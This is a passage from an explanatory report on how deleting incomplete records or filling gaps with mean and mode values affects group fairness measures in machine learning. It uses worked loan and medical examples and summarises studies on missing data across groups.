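# Mean and mode imputation or deletion: how the handling of missing values affects group fairness in machine learning

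## What are deletion, mean imputation and mode imputation, and how is group fairness measured?

A missing value is an entry that a dataset should contain but does not, such as an income that a loan applicant left blank. *Missing the missing values* (Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 45% of the datasets in the UCI repository, a public collection popular with machine learning researchers, have missing values. A model learns from many past records to predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay. Many training methods need a value in every cell, so someone has to deal with the incomplete records before training starts.

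The way an analyst handles missing values affects group fairness as well as accuracy. Researchers on group fairness compare a model's decisions across groups that differ in a protected attribute, such as sex, race or age. If one group's records have more missing values than another's, the handling method affects that group more. The pattern of which values are missing, and for whom, is called missingness.

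### Three simple remedies

Deletion, also called listwise deletion or complete-case analysis, drops every record that has at least one missing value. Mean imputation fills each gap in a numerical column with the average of that column's recorded values. Mode imputation fills each gap in a categorical column with that column's most frequent recorded value. The invented table below has six past borrowers, three from a privileged group A and three from an unprivileged group B, with one income and one housing status missing.

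| Borrower | Group | Income (thousands) | Housing | Repaid | After deletion | After mean and mode imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 60 | owns | yes | kept | 60, owns |
| 2 | A | 50 | owns | yes | kept | 50, owns |
| 3 | A | 40 | rents | no | kept | 40, rents |
| 4 | B | 30 | owns | yes | kept | 30, owns |
| 5 | B | gap | rents | no | dropped | **40**, rents |
| 6 | B | 20 | gap | yes | dropped | 20, **owns** |

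Deletion removes borrowers 5 and 6. Only two of the twelve income and housing cells were empty, but deletion discards a third of the records, including borrower 6's recorded income. Group B shrinks from half of the data to a quarter. Mean imputation gives borrower 5 the average of the five recorded incomes, 200 / 5 = 40, which is higher than any recorded income in group B. Mode imputation makes borrower 6 an owner, because three of the five recorded housing entries are "owns" and two are "rents". Imputation keeps all six records, two of them with an imputed value.

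The share of records lost to deletion grows quickly as columns are added. If ten columns each lack 5% of their values, independently of one another, only about 60% of records are complete (0.95^10). *Ad-hoc solutions*, a section of Stef van Buuren's online textbook on imputation, cites an estimate that more than half of the records in political science datasets are incomplete on average.

Deletion is nevertheless the default in SPSS, SAS and Stata, three widely used statistical packages. *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques* (Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel, 2026) cites a review across disciplines in which 81% of studies used deletion and 14% filled each gap with a single value. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also found that four common libraries for measuring and reducing unfairness either remove rows or columns with gaps or rely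 on the user having already done so.

### The three missingness mechanisms

How much harm a remedy does depends on why the values are missing. The standard classification of these reasons goes back to Donald Rubin, who worked out in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) when an analyst may ignore the process that caused values to be missing. Let M equal 1 when a value is missing and 0 when it is present, and split the data into the observed part, X_obs, and the missing part, X_mis.

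Values are missing completely at random (MCAR) when the chance of a gap is unrelated to any data, recorded or not:

P(M = 1 | X_obs, X_mis) = P(M = 1)

A scanner that blanks the income field on haphazardly chosen loan forms would produce gaps of this kind.

Values are missing at random (MAR) when the chance of a gap depends only on recorded data:

P(M = 1 | X_obs, X_mis) = P(M = 1 | X_obs)

Suppose group B skips the income question twice as often as group A, but within each group high and low earners skip it equally often. Because group membership is recorded, the missing incomes are classed as missing at random (MAR). The name is misleading, since the chance that an income is missing depends systematically on group.

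Values are missing not at random (MNAR) when the probability that they are missing depends on the values themselves or on other unrecorded information, even after accounting for the recorded data. For example, low earners might leave the income field blank because their income is low.

Statisticians have not used these terms consistently. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that Rubin's 1976 paper did not mention MCAR, and that later authors use MAR for two conditions of different strength, one about the pattern of gaps that occurred and one about every pattern that could have occurred. Some statisticians also count gaps in an outcome as MCAR when they depend on other, fully recorded columns. That usage would be confusing in a fairness study, because it would label gaps that depend on race or sex "completely random", although they are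 MAR under the definitions above.

These gaps are MAR only if the analyst uses the group column. Enders (2022), in *Introduction to Missing Data*, describes "MNAR by omission", in which the analyst handles the gaps but leaves out the variable that explains them. A lender could create this situation by removing race from the file before filling in missing incomes, if race is related both to income and to the chance that income is missing.

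### What the data can reveal about the mechanism

An analyst can partly check MCAR against the data. If values in one column are missing haphazardly, people with and without a value there should be similar in the other columns. Enders illustrates this with artificial data on 275 people, each with a score for depression and a score for perceived control over pain. Enders deleted about half of the depression scores in three different ways, and each time compared the average perceived-control score of people with and without a depression score.

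| How Enders deleted depression scores | Average control score, depression missing | Average control score, depression recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Haphazardly (MCAR) | 20.52 | 20.08 |
| More often for people with low control (MAR) | 17.19 | 23.27 |
| More often for people with high depression (MNAR) | 19.13 | 21.47 |

The difference under haphazard deletion is well within the range expected by chance. Under both systematic rules, the difference is far too large to be due to chance, and it is in the same direction. Someone with only the recorded scores could rule out MCAR in those two cases but could not tell which rule had been applied.

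Roderick Little's 1988 test extends this comparison to many columns at once. The analyst sorts records into sets by which values are missing, then measures how far each set's averages are from those estimated for the whole sample. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues ran the test on six datasets from fairness research and rejected MCAR for all of them (p < 0.001). *Testing MCAR via covariances* (Aleksić, 2025) introduced a more sensitive test, based on the covariances between the data and the indicators of which values are present. It outperformed Little's test in every simulated scenario.

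Passing such a test does not establish MCAR. Berrett and Samworth (2022), in *Optimal nonparametric testing of Missing Completely At Random*, prove that some departures from MCAR cannot be detected by any test. In their simplest example, a variable has a standard normal distribution, but only its non-negative values are recorded. The data are MNAR, yet the recorded values look exactly like a random half of a sample from a distribution with no negative values.

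Distinguishing MAR from MNAR is harder. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proved that for any MNAR model of a dataset, there is a MAR model that fits the recorded values equally well. The two models differ only in their predictions for the missing values, which are unobserved. When two or more columns have missing values, analysts can sometimes refute a stricter, column-by-column version of MAR, according to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), but they can never verify it.

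So a researcher who wants to know how a missingness mechanism affects fairness has good reason to start with complete data and remove values from it. Bhatti and colleagues did this with three datasets, under each of the three mechanisms. But the experimenters choose the rules for removing values, and values in real data may go missing in other ways.

### Measuring differences between groups

Y = 1 denotes the favourable outcome (the borrower repays), Ŷ = 1 a favourable prediction (the lender approves the loan), S = 1 the privileged group and S = 0 the unprivileged group. The experiments on missing values repeatedly use three differences between the groups to measure fairness.

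Statistical parity difference (SPD) compares how often each group gets the favourable decision:

SPD = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0)

The equal opportunity difference compares true positive rates, that is, approval rates among people who would in fact repay:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 0)

The false positive rate gap makes the same comparison among people who would not repay:

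P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = 0)

In an example with 100 applicants from each group, 60 in group A and 40 in group B would repay. These shares are the groups' base rates.

| | Group A | Group B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, of those who would repay | 48 of 60 (80%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 0.10 (equal opportunity difference) |
| Approved, of those who would not | 12 of 40 (30%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 0.20 (false positive rate gap) |
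| Approved, of all applicants | 60 of 100 (60%) | 34 of 100 (34%) | 0.26 (SPD) |

SPD is larger than either of the other gaps because it also reflects the difference in base rates. A group's approval rate equals its base rate times its true positive rate, plus the share who would not repay times its false positive rate. If half of each group would repay, the same true and false positive rates would give an SPD of 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

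A well-known objection to SPD is that even a perfect predictor violates statistical parity when base rates differ. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raised it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, which introduced the equal opportunity criterion. In the example, a lender who approved exactly the people who would repay would have an SPD of 0.20, with both other gaps at zero. They added that a lender could reach parity by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other. Equal opportunity takes the recorded outcome as the truth, which is a weakness because past prejudice may have shaped that outcome.

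The measures often move together. In simulations by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, the rank correlation between SPD and a measure that averages the gaps in true and false positive rates was above 0.84 in absolute value. For the equal opportunity difference, the correlations were known only to exceed 0.59. A finding about SPD alone is therefore weaker evidence about equal opportunity than about the averaged measure.

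Papers differ on the sign of SPD. *Missing the missing values* and Bhatti and colleagues subtract the unprivileged group's rate from the privileged group's, as above, so a positive SPD means that the privileged group does better. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), the paper behind a widely used software toolkit, documents the opposite order. The rest of this report uses privileged minus unprivileged. Zero means parity under either convention, and a change from 0.10 to −0.10 leaves the disparity the same size but in favour of the unprivileged group. The labels "favourable" and "privileged" also need care. In COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending in Florida, the favourable outcome is to avoid rearrest, and researchers usually treat women as the privileged group.

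All these comparisons require a record of each person's group and outcome. Missing protected attributes or outcomes are a different problem with its own methods, such as the corrections for estimated group membership in *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024).

### Two meanings of bias

Statisticians and fairness researchers often mean different things by "bias". Statistical bias is a systematic error in an estimate, the gap between its average value and the true value. In fairness research, the word often refers to a disparity between groups, and *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) criticizes studies of gender or racial bias for frequently leaving the term undefined.

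A remedy for missing values can reduce one and increase the other. Suppose that borrower 5 in the first table really earns 25, and that a lender approves anyone with an income of at least 35. On the true incomes all of group A and nobody in group B gets a loan, so SPD is 1. Mean imputation gives borrower 5 an income of 40 and hence a loan, and SPD falls to 0.67. Meanwhile the average income in group B has risen from its true value of 25 to 30, an error that becomes statistical bias if it recurs from sample to sample. Entering the correct income would remove the error and restore the full disparity. (Borrower 5, as it happens, did not repay.)

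Conversely, *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) shows that imposing fairness constraints on statistically biased training data can make decisions more unfair. Measures of disparity can also be statistically biased. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that several common measures are too high on average, because sampling noise makes groups look different even when the model performs equally well for them. This inflation is worst in small samples. It doesn't affect a signed difference such as SPD, because positive and negative errors cancel, but it does affect the absolute value of that difference.

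### The proposal to keep incomplete records

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues object to deletion as the routine first step in fairness research. When one group has more missing values than others, deleting incomplete records can leave it under-represented in the training data. They also found that SPD tended to be closer to zero among incomplete records than among the rest, so deletion discards the part of the data with the smaller disparity. They would keep these records and either train a model that accepts missing values or impute the values, most simply with the mean or the mode.

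In the first table, deletion discards borrower 6's known income and repayment history because the housing status is missing. Simple imputation keeps both, but it adds an invented entry, "owns", which the model will use as if it were observed. Whether this helps groups with more missing values depends on whether the benefit of the retained values outweighs the harm from the invented ones.

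## Why are some groups' records less complete than others'?

Some values are missing because the person filling in a form left them out, and others because of choices made by whoever wrote the questions or decided what to measure. Any of these causes can leave protected groups with more missing values, even when nobody considered group membership. The cause also determines the missingness mechanism.

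### Surveys and forms

In *Fairness and Missing Values*, Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2019) linked common causes of missing values to common causes of unfair decisions, and they kept these links in their larger 2021 study. In their view, some kinds of missing values share origins with three causes of unfairness: self-reporting bias (people withhold or misstate sensitive facts), confirmation bias (an observer looks for evidence that fits a prior belief) and prejudice in past decisions. The examples in the table are illustrative.

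| Cause of the gap | Example | Link to unfairness in the map |
|---|---|---|
| No answer given | An applicant refuses to state an income | Strong |
| Unusable answer | A respondent misreads the question and enters something impossible | Strong |
| Question does not apply | A form asks only parents about childcare | Strong |
| Drop-out | A respondent abandons a long questionnaire halfway | Weaker |
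| Random omission by design | A survey puts each question to a random subset of people | Weaker |
| Loss in processing | A data-entry error wipes out a value | Weaker |

People may refuse to answer because they expect a truthful answer to count against them. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give the example of women who do not declare how many children they have, but leave open whether they fare better or worse than women who answer. Harris, Bather and colleagues (2025), in *Incomplete Family History and Meeting Algorithmic Criteria for Genetic Evaluation*, suggest a similar reason for gaps in medical records: Black and Hispanic patients and older adults may be less willing to share sensitive information after bad experiences with health care.

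There is experimental evidence that a sensitive question can cause gaps. In *Citizenship question effects on household survey response*, Brown and Heggeness (2025) used a randomized trial of a US survey form with and without a question about citizenship. The question reduced response most in households with noncitizens who were ineligible for a Social Security number. Some people left household members off the form, and others stopped partway through the online version. Households with noncitizens were also much more likely to leave the citizenship question blank. So the map should probably give drop-out a stronger link, at least where a sensitive question prompts it.

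The Current Population Survey, the official monthly survey of US households, asks about birthplace and citizenship. Fear of immigration enforcement could have led more respondents to refuse these questions in 2025, but *Why the Decline in the Foreign-Born in the Monthly Household Survey* found no increase in the share who were unable or unwilling to answer. The Center for Immigration Studies, which published the analysis, campaigns for lower immigration. The overall share could stay stable even if the rate changed within a small group, and it does not count people whom a respondent left off the form.

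When groups interpret the same wording differently, misunderstood questions lead to more missing answers in some groups than in others. People may also skip a question because it doesn't apply to them, in which case there may be no true value to fill in. For example, someone without children has no childcare bill, so the average bill among parents in the dataset would be a poor value to impute.

The map is a classification based on reasoning, and the researchers did not estimate how strong its links are. They also could not trace how the gaps in their own datasets arose. For Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, they could only suggest that people had skipped individual questions.

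### Three routes through medical care

In medicine, someone other than the patient often decides whether to record a value. Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, reviewed the medical literature and described three scenarios in which these decisions leave different gaps in different groups' records. Their causal diagram for each scenario uses G for group membership, Y for the patient's condition, X₁ for a measurement that is always recorded and X₂ for one that is sometimes missing. O₂ equals 1 when X₂ is recorded.

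In all three diagrams, the group can affect how common the condition is and how it shows up in the two measurements. The diagrams differ in what determines O₂.

| Scenario | What determines whether X₂ is recorded | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access to care | Group membership (G → O₂) | MAR |
| Guidelines built on another group | A recorded measurement (X₁ → O₂) | MAR |
| Testing only when a finding is expected | The value itself, or something unrecorded that is related to it (X₂ → O₂) | MNAR |

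The two MAR labels assume that the group is on record and that no unrecorded factor drives both the gaps and the values.

Some patients have limited access to care because they live far from a hospital, lack insurance or cannot easily travel. They have fewer check-ups and advanced tests, so their histories are sparse. A review, *Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records* (2025), cites work on patients who delayed care or struggled to afford it. Their records often lacked conditions that they reported themselves. In the simplest case, gaps occur haphazardly within each group, and only their frequency differs between groups.

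Guidelines developed on one group cause gaps in records when clinicians apply them to everyone. Cardiovascular research has concentrated on men. Men with heart failure more often report chest pain, while women may have fatigue instead. If clinicians order heart scans in response to chest pain, more women will go without one. Jeanselme and colleagues cite a difference in scanning rates between men and women that is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

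Clinicians also test when they suspect something is wrong, so a missing result can be a sign of good health. General practitioners, for instance, are more likely to record the weight of patients who are underweight or overweight. Several studies that Jeanselme and colleagues cite found that sicker patients have more complete records. In *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) predicted deaths in intensive care over the next 12 hours using only how often staff took each measurement and how many hours lacked one. Their model scored 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that used patients' characteristics and test results scored 0.85.

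### How gaps can differ without a direct effect of group

In the diagrams for guidelines and for testing on suspicion, group membership affects the measurements, and the measurements affect who gets tested. Missing values therefore differ by group, even though no arrow runs directly from group membership to missingness.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that clinicians scan 90% of heart-failure patients who report chest pain and 20% of those who do not, whatever their sex. If 60% of the men and 30% of the women report chest pain, the scanning rates are:

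- Men: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%
- Women: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41%

The scan is missing for 38% of men and 59% of women. This 21-point difference equals the difference between men's and women's rates of chest pain (0.3) times the effect of chest pain on the chance of being scanned (0.7). It disappears if an analyst compares only men and women with the same symptom, which is possible here because the records include chest pain.

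Analysts can't make that comparison when clinicians test only if they suspect a problem, because the variable that would explain the difference is itself missing. If doctors tend not to record normal weights, a group with more patients of normal weight will have more gaps. An analyst who saw only the group difference might attribute it to poor access to care and treat the gaps as random within each group, when they are concentrated among people of normal weight.

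### Measured differences

The size of these differences varies widely between kinds of record. Chavez-Yenter, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, examined the records of 522,105 primary care patients in two health systems, one in Utah and one in New York. Shi and colleagues counted the hours without a reading during the first day of intensive care at a Boston hospital, adjusting for severity of illness and other characteristics. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit files to census and tax records. Even the 2025 studies use older data, with intensive care records from 2001 to 2012 and credit figures from 2020.

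| Missing item | White | Black | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any family medical history, Utah | 29.2% | 45.7% | Chavez-Yenter and colleagues |
| Family history of cancer, Utah | 57.2% | 82.7% | Chavez-Yenter and colleagues |
| Family history of cancer, New York | 66.2% | 75.6% | Chavez-Yenter and colleagues |
| Blood oxygen reading, share of hours | 10.8% | 12.9% | Shi and colleagues |
| Temperature reading, share of hours | 62.1% | 65.9% | Shi and colleagues |
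| Credit score at age 35 | 4% | 7% | Bakker and colleagues |

The completeness of family history records also differs by sex and language. In New York, family cancer history was missing for 65.1% of women and 77.0% of men, and for 68.9% of English speakers and 84.9% of Spanish speakers. Some of these blanks may be correct, since a patient with no affected relatives may have nothing to enter. The gap in Utah for family history of any kind is harder to explain this way.

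Differences between groups were smaller and less consistent in intensive care. Black and Hispanic patients had fewer blood pressure readings than White patients, but Shi and colleagues found no significant difference in the hours without a reading. Laboratory tests showed no consistent pattern by race.

A group that receives one blood test less often doesn't necessarily receive other blood tests less often. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (2021) found that White patients received an arterial blood gas test, which measures oxygen directly, in 5.6% of hospital encounters, compared with 3.4% for Asian patients, 2.8% for Black patients and 1.9% for Hispanic patients, even though severity scores were similar. But *Potential source of bias in AI models* (2025), a study of 15,601 intensive care patients with sepsis, found that Black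 patients had slightly higher odds of a first-day lactate test than White patients (odds ratio 1.19). Women had fewer repeat tests than men.

Credit files are nearly complete for most groups. At age 35, 5% of Asian, 7% of Hispanic, and 11% of American Indian and Alaska Native people had no credit score. The share was 9% for people whose parents were in the poorest fifth by income and 2% for those whose parents were in the richest fifth. Bakker and colleagues call the differences modest, though the rate for American Indian and Alaska Native people is nearly three times the rate for White people. Their study could not include people without Social Security numbers.

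Completeness also depends on the scoring company's rules. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, estimated that about 12.5% of US adults had no credit score in 2020. About 2.7% had no credit record, and 9.8% had a record that had not produced a score. The model they used had a fairly narrow definition of a scorable record, whereas the one Bakker and colleagues used scores more people with short histories. Kambara and Luce did not break their figures down by group.

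Official surveys can miss some people entirely. *Masking Real Unemployment*, which used data from 2003 to 2019, put nonresponse in the Current Population Survey at roughly 13% overall and about 30% for young Black men. Neither deletion nor mean imputation can help here, because these people have no partial record to drop or complete.

### Weak correlations in the fairness datasets

In the datasets that fairness researchers commonly use, missing values are much more weakly linked to group membership. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rejected MCAR for all six datasets they studied, but found only small correlations between missing values and either the protected attributes or the outcome. They attributed this partly to the small number of missing values. Incomplete rows made up between 3.3% and 7.4% of four of the datasets, 13.5% of an autism screening dataset and 20.3% of a dataset of Titanic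 passengers.

The two results are compatible. Little's test covers every column, so it can reject MCAR because of columns unrelated to race or sex. It also detects very small differences in large samples. With Adult's 48,842 rows, even a correlation of 0.02 between two columns would be statistically significant at the 0.001 level.

The test's result also depends on which records it includes. Harris and colleagues applied it to the two health systems that Chavez-Yenter and colleagues had studied. They found no evidence against MCAR in Utah (p = 0.47) and strong evidence against it in New York (p < 0.001). But they had already excluded everyone without a family history of cancer on record, 61.3% of patients in Utah and 73.2% in New York. The Utah result therefore applies only to the few missing values that remained, nearly all of them in race and ethnicity.

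A small correlation can also conceal a large difference in rates. If m_A and m_B are the shares of groups A and B with a gap, m is the overall share and w is group B's share of the data, the correlation between having a gap and belonging to group B is:

r = (m_B − m_A) × √(w(1 − w)) / √(m(1 − m))

Among White and Black patients in Utah, cancer history is missing 25.5 percentage points more often for Black patients. The correlation between race and missingness is only 0.095, because Black patients make up just 3.5% of the two groups combined. This correlation is the gap in missing rates times the standard deviation of race, divided by the standard deviation of missingness (0.255 × 0.184 / 0.493). With equally large groups, the same missing rates would give a correlation of 0.28. Dropping every patient whose cancer history is missing would cut the Black share from 3.5% to 1.4%.

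A weak correlation between group and missingness sometimes does mean that the gaps matter little. If two equally large groups have gaps in 2% and 6% of their records, the correlation is only about 0.10, even though records in the second group are three times as likely to have a gap. Deleting the incomplete records would reduce that group's share of the data only from 50% to 49%. Most of the fairness datasets have few incomplete rows, so they are closer to this case than to the Utah records.

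Checking correlations one column at a time can also fail to reveal gaps that depend on group and outcome together. In this invented example, each group has 200 borrowers, half of whom repaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete records among 100 who repaid | 0 | 20 |
| Incomplete records among 100 who did not | 20 | 0 |
| Repayment rate, all records | 50% | 50% |
| Repayment rate, complete records only | 100 of 180 (56%) | 80 of 180 (44%) |

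Records are incomplete for 10% of each group, and for 10% of both those who repaid and those who did not. Missingness is therefore uncorrelated with group and with repayment, but deleting the incomplete records creates an 11-point difference in repayment rates between groups whose rates were equal.

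## How can deleting incomplete records widen group disparities?

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers, 800 from group A and 200 from group B, and half of each group repaid. Income is missing for 10% of group A, 60% of the group B borrowers who repaid and 20% of the group B borrowers who defaulted. This could happen if the branch that serves group B completes old files only when it has a debt to collect. The incomes are missing at random (MAR), because whether one is missing depends only on group and repayment, both of which the lender has recorded.

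| | All records | Repaid | Records after deletion | Repaid, after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 400 (50%) | 720 | 360 (50%) |
| Group B | 200 | 100 (50%) | 120 | 40 (33.3%) |

Deletion cuts group B's share of the data from 20% to 14.3%. As in the previous example, it also creates a false difference in repayment rates, this time of 16.7 percentage points. Collecting more data of the same kind would make up for the lost records but would not remove the false difference.

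### Fewer records to learn from

Deletion removes 10% of group A's records and 40% of group B's. Even if the gaps in group B's records were random, a loss of this size would make estimates for the group less reliable. A repayment rate of 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points with 200 records and 4.6 points with 120. Group A's standard error rises only from 1.8 to 1.9 points.

Most training methods also minimize the average error over all records, so errors on group B count for less when its share falls. This matters most when the groups need different prediction rules, for example because people with the same income repay at different rates in each group. If one rule suits both groups, group A's records help the model predict for group B, so the lost records matter less.

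### A false difference in repayment rates

Bayes' rule shows how the skewed records affect predictions for individual applicants. Let k₁ be the share of a group's repayers whose records survive deletion and k₀ the share of its defaulters whose records survive. If gaps are haphazard among the group's repayers and among its defaulters, then at every income:

odds of repayment after deletion = true odds × k₁ / k₀

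For group A the ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so the odds don't change. For group B it is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, so the odds halve. A group B applicant with a true 60% chance of repaying (odds of 1.5) appears to have a 43% chance (odds of 0.75). A lender who approves anyone above 50% would reject this applicant and approve a group A applicant with the same true chance. To be approved, a group B applicant would need a true chance of repaying above about 67%.

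This calculation assumes that the model can tell the groups apart, either from the group column or from a related one, such as postcode. If the predictors carried no information about group, the error would be the same for both groups. The lender keeps the records of 80% of all repayers and 88% of all defaulters, so a 60% chance of repayment would appear as 58% in either group.

Deletion can also favour group B. If income were missing for 20% of its repayers and 60% of its defaulters, 80 repayers and 40 defaulters would remain. Group B's apparent repayment rate would then be 66.7%, creating a false gap of 16.7 points in its favour. So deletion does not always hurt the group with more missing values. Some experiments have found smaller disparities after deletion than after imputation.

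Wang and Singh (2021), in *Analyzing the impact of missing values and selection bias on fairness*, tested the effect of such skewed records with simulated data. They trained a logistic regression on each of three sets of 5,000 records, with the gap between women's and men's rates of the favourable outcome growing from one set to the next. They measured disparity with the p%-rule, which compares the two groups' rates of favourable predictions by dividing the lower rate by the higher. A value of 1 means the rates are equal, and a common rule of thumb is that a value below 0.8 is discriminatory.

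| Favourable outcomes in the training data | Accuracy | p%-rule | Women wrongly rejected | Men wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women 51%, men 51% | 76.8% | 0.91 | 36.7% | 25.9% |
| Women 43%, men 59% | 77.0% | 0.78 | 42.3% | 23.9% |
| Women 36%, men 66% | 77.1% | 0.54 | 46.6% | 19.9% |

"Wrongly rejected" is the false negative rate, the share of people with the favourable outcome for whom the model predicted the unfavourable one. The disparity arose even though the model did not use sex, the protected attribute, as a predictor. A developer who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed it. However, Wang and Singh evaluated each model on test sets with all three levels of skew, so the figures do not show separately what would happen in an unskewed population.

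### Errors that an audit misses

An auditor who checks a model's fairness only on complete records can be misled, even if deletion played no part in building the model. Suppose a model approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in group A, but only 50% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in group B. The table compares the auditor's results from the 840 complete records with the true figures for all 1,000 people.

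| Difference, A minus B | Complete records | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate (SPD) | 26.7 points | 20 points |
| Approval rate among repayers (equal opportunity difference) | 30 points | 30 points |
| Accuracy | 3.3 points | 10 points |

The audit overstates SPD and understates the accuracy gap by two-thirds. The model is better at rejecting group B's defaulters than at approving its repayers, and deletion leaves twice as many defaulters as repayers among those that remain in the group. The equal opportunity difference is correct because it is calculated only from repayers, and in this example chance alone determines which of each group's repayers have missing values. It would also be wrong if repayers with low incomes were more likely to have missing values.

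Zhang and Long (2021), in *Assessing Fairness in the Presence of Missing Data*, worked out how far such an audit can be off. They define the accuracy parity gap as the absolute difference between two groups' average prediction errors. With high probability, the gap measured on complete records differs from the gap for everyone by no more than

(d_A + d_B) + (e_A + e_B)

The d terms measure how much each group's complete records differ from the whole group. The e terms are sampling error, which shrinks roughly as √(log n / n), where n is the number of complete records in the group. The d terms are zero under MCAR. They are also zero if values are missing completely at random within each group but at different rates, because the comparison uses a separate average for each group. In the loan example, d_B is above zero and stays there however much data is collected.

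The guarantee is loose in practice. In a simulation with 50,000 people per group and missingness that depended only on group, the bound put the accuracy gap between 0 and 0.25, and the true gap was about 0.13. Zhang and Long consider this range informative because it rules out extreme unfairness, but since it includes 0, an auditor could not conclude from it that any disparity exists.

They also removed values from COMPAS, the reoffending dataset, and trained a random forest on the complete records to predict rearrest within two years. They estimated the accuracy gap between men and women from those records and compared it with the gap in a separate half of the data that had no missing values. The estimate was off by an average of 1.2 percentage points under MCAR, 1.5 under MAR and 5.3 under MNAR. The error grew when they raised the ratio of men to women from 1 to 9 while keeping the sample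 at 800 people. Deletion can therefore make a disparity harder to measure, as well as larger, by shrinking the smaller group.

### Applicants with gaps

A model trained only on complete records may be unable to score a new applicant whose income is missing. If future applicants are missing income data at the same rates as past ones, this affects 10% of group A and 40% of group B.

Suppose the lender uses the model from the audit example and automatically rejects incomplete applications. Approval rates fall to 45% in group A and 14% in group B, and SPD rises from 20 to 31 points. Among people who would repay, the lender approves 72% in group A and 20% in group B, so the equal opportunity difference rises from 30 to 52 points. An audit of complete records would still show an equal opportunity difference of 30 points. The lender could instead ask applicants for the missing income or send their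 files to a loan officer, but both options delay the decision, and group B would face this delay four times as often.

If the gaps recur, the halved odds are accurate for group B applicants who state their income, because they repay less often than the rest of the group. The harm then falls on the people without a score. If the gaps came from old paperwork and new applicants all state their income, everyone gets a score, but group B's scores are too low. In a related result, *Validity of Complete Case Analysis Depends on the Target Population* (2024), an epidemiological study of treatment effects, found that when covariates were missing only for people outside the population of interest, deletion gave unbiased estimates unless missingness was associated with the outcome.

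### When deletion is safe

Deletion causes no systematic error under MCAR, because the complete records are then a random sample of all records. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues accept that deletion then gives adequate estimates if the sample is large. For fairness, even the smallest group has to be large enough. If a scanner blanked 40% of all incomes at random, group B would keep its 20% share but shrink from 200 records to 120.

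Deletion can also be safe when gaps are far from random. Let R = 1 for a complete record. If, among people with the same predictors X, repayers and defaulters are equally likely to have a gap, then

P(Y = 1 | X, R = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X)

The complete records show the true relation between the predictors and repayment if the gaps are unrelated to repayment once the predictors are known. This holds even if low earners leave out their income because it is low, which is MNAR. The loan example doesn't meet this condition because, at any given income, group B's repayers are three times as likely as its defaulters to have a gap.

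Some complete records must also remain at every income level, and the model must be correctly specified, or able to represent the true relation. Suppose the chance of repaying rises steeply at low incomes and then levels off. A straight line fitted mostly to high earners would be too flat and overestimate repayment among low earners, so the errors would be larger in a group with more low earners.

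The predictors must also include any variable that affects both which values are missing and the outcome, and group membership may be one such variable. Even when deletion does not bias the model, it can distort an audit. If few low earners have complete records, approval rates among complete records will differ from those among all applicants.

### What causal graphs say can be recovered

In *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020) used causal graphs to work out which quantities an analyst can recover when whole records are missing. In their main example, a lender has data only on people who received loans in the past. Past lending decisions therefore determine whose records are in the data, much as deletion does.

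If past decisions depended on applicants' features, approval and error rates calculated from the remaining records are generally wrong for the whole population, however large the dataset. An algorithm that equalizes these rates between groups in the training data may therefore not equalize them among all applicants. This is true whether or not the past decisions were fair.

Whether the chance of repayment given the recorded features and group, P(Y | X, S), can be recovered depends on how the lender made past decisions.

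| Basis of past decisions | Is P(Y \| X, S) recoverable? |
|---|---|
| Recorded features and group only, as in a fully automated system | Yes |
| Also something unrecorded that affects repayment only through recorded features | Yes |
| Also something unrecorded that affects repayment directly | No |

A judge deciding on bail, for example, may notice that a defendant's family came to court. If family support also affects reoffending and nobody records it, the data on released defendants cannot show how likely other defendants with the same recorded features are to reoffend. The direction of causation also matters, because the simple estimate in the second row of the table is unreliable if the outcome shapes the features, as when skill determines test scores.

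In all three cases, recovering P(X), the distribution of features among all applicants, requires outside data. If group also affects repayment directly, a model that includes group can still be right, but a simple estimate that leaves it out will be wrong.

Goel and colleagues then tested several fairness methods on Adult, the census dataset on income, and on COMPAS. They deleted training records with a low chance of the favourable outcome, as predicted by a logistic regression, and left the test data intact. The clearest comparison is for a method that weights training records to make group and outcome independent. The table gives the size of each disparity in the test data, regardless of which group it favours.

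| | Trained on all records | Trained after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, SPD | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Adult, equal opportunity difference | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| COMPAS, SPD | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| COMPAS, equal opportunity difference | 0.01 | 0.23 |

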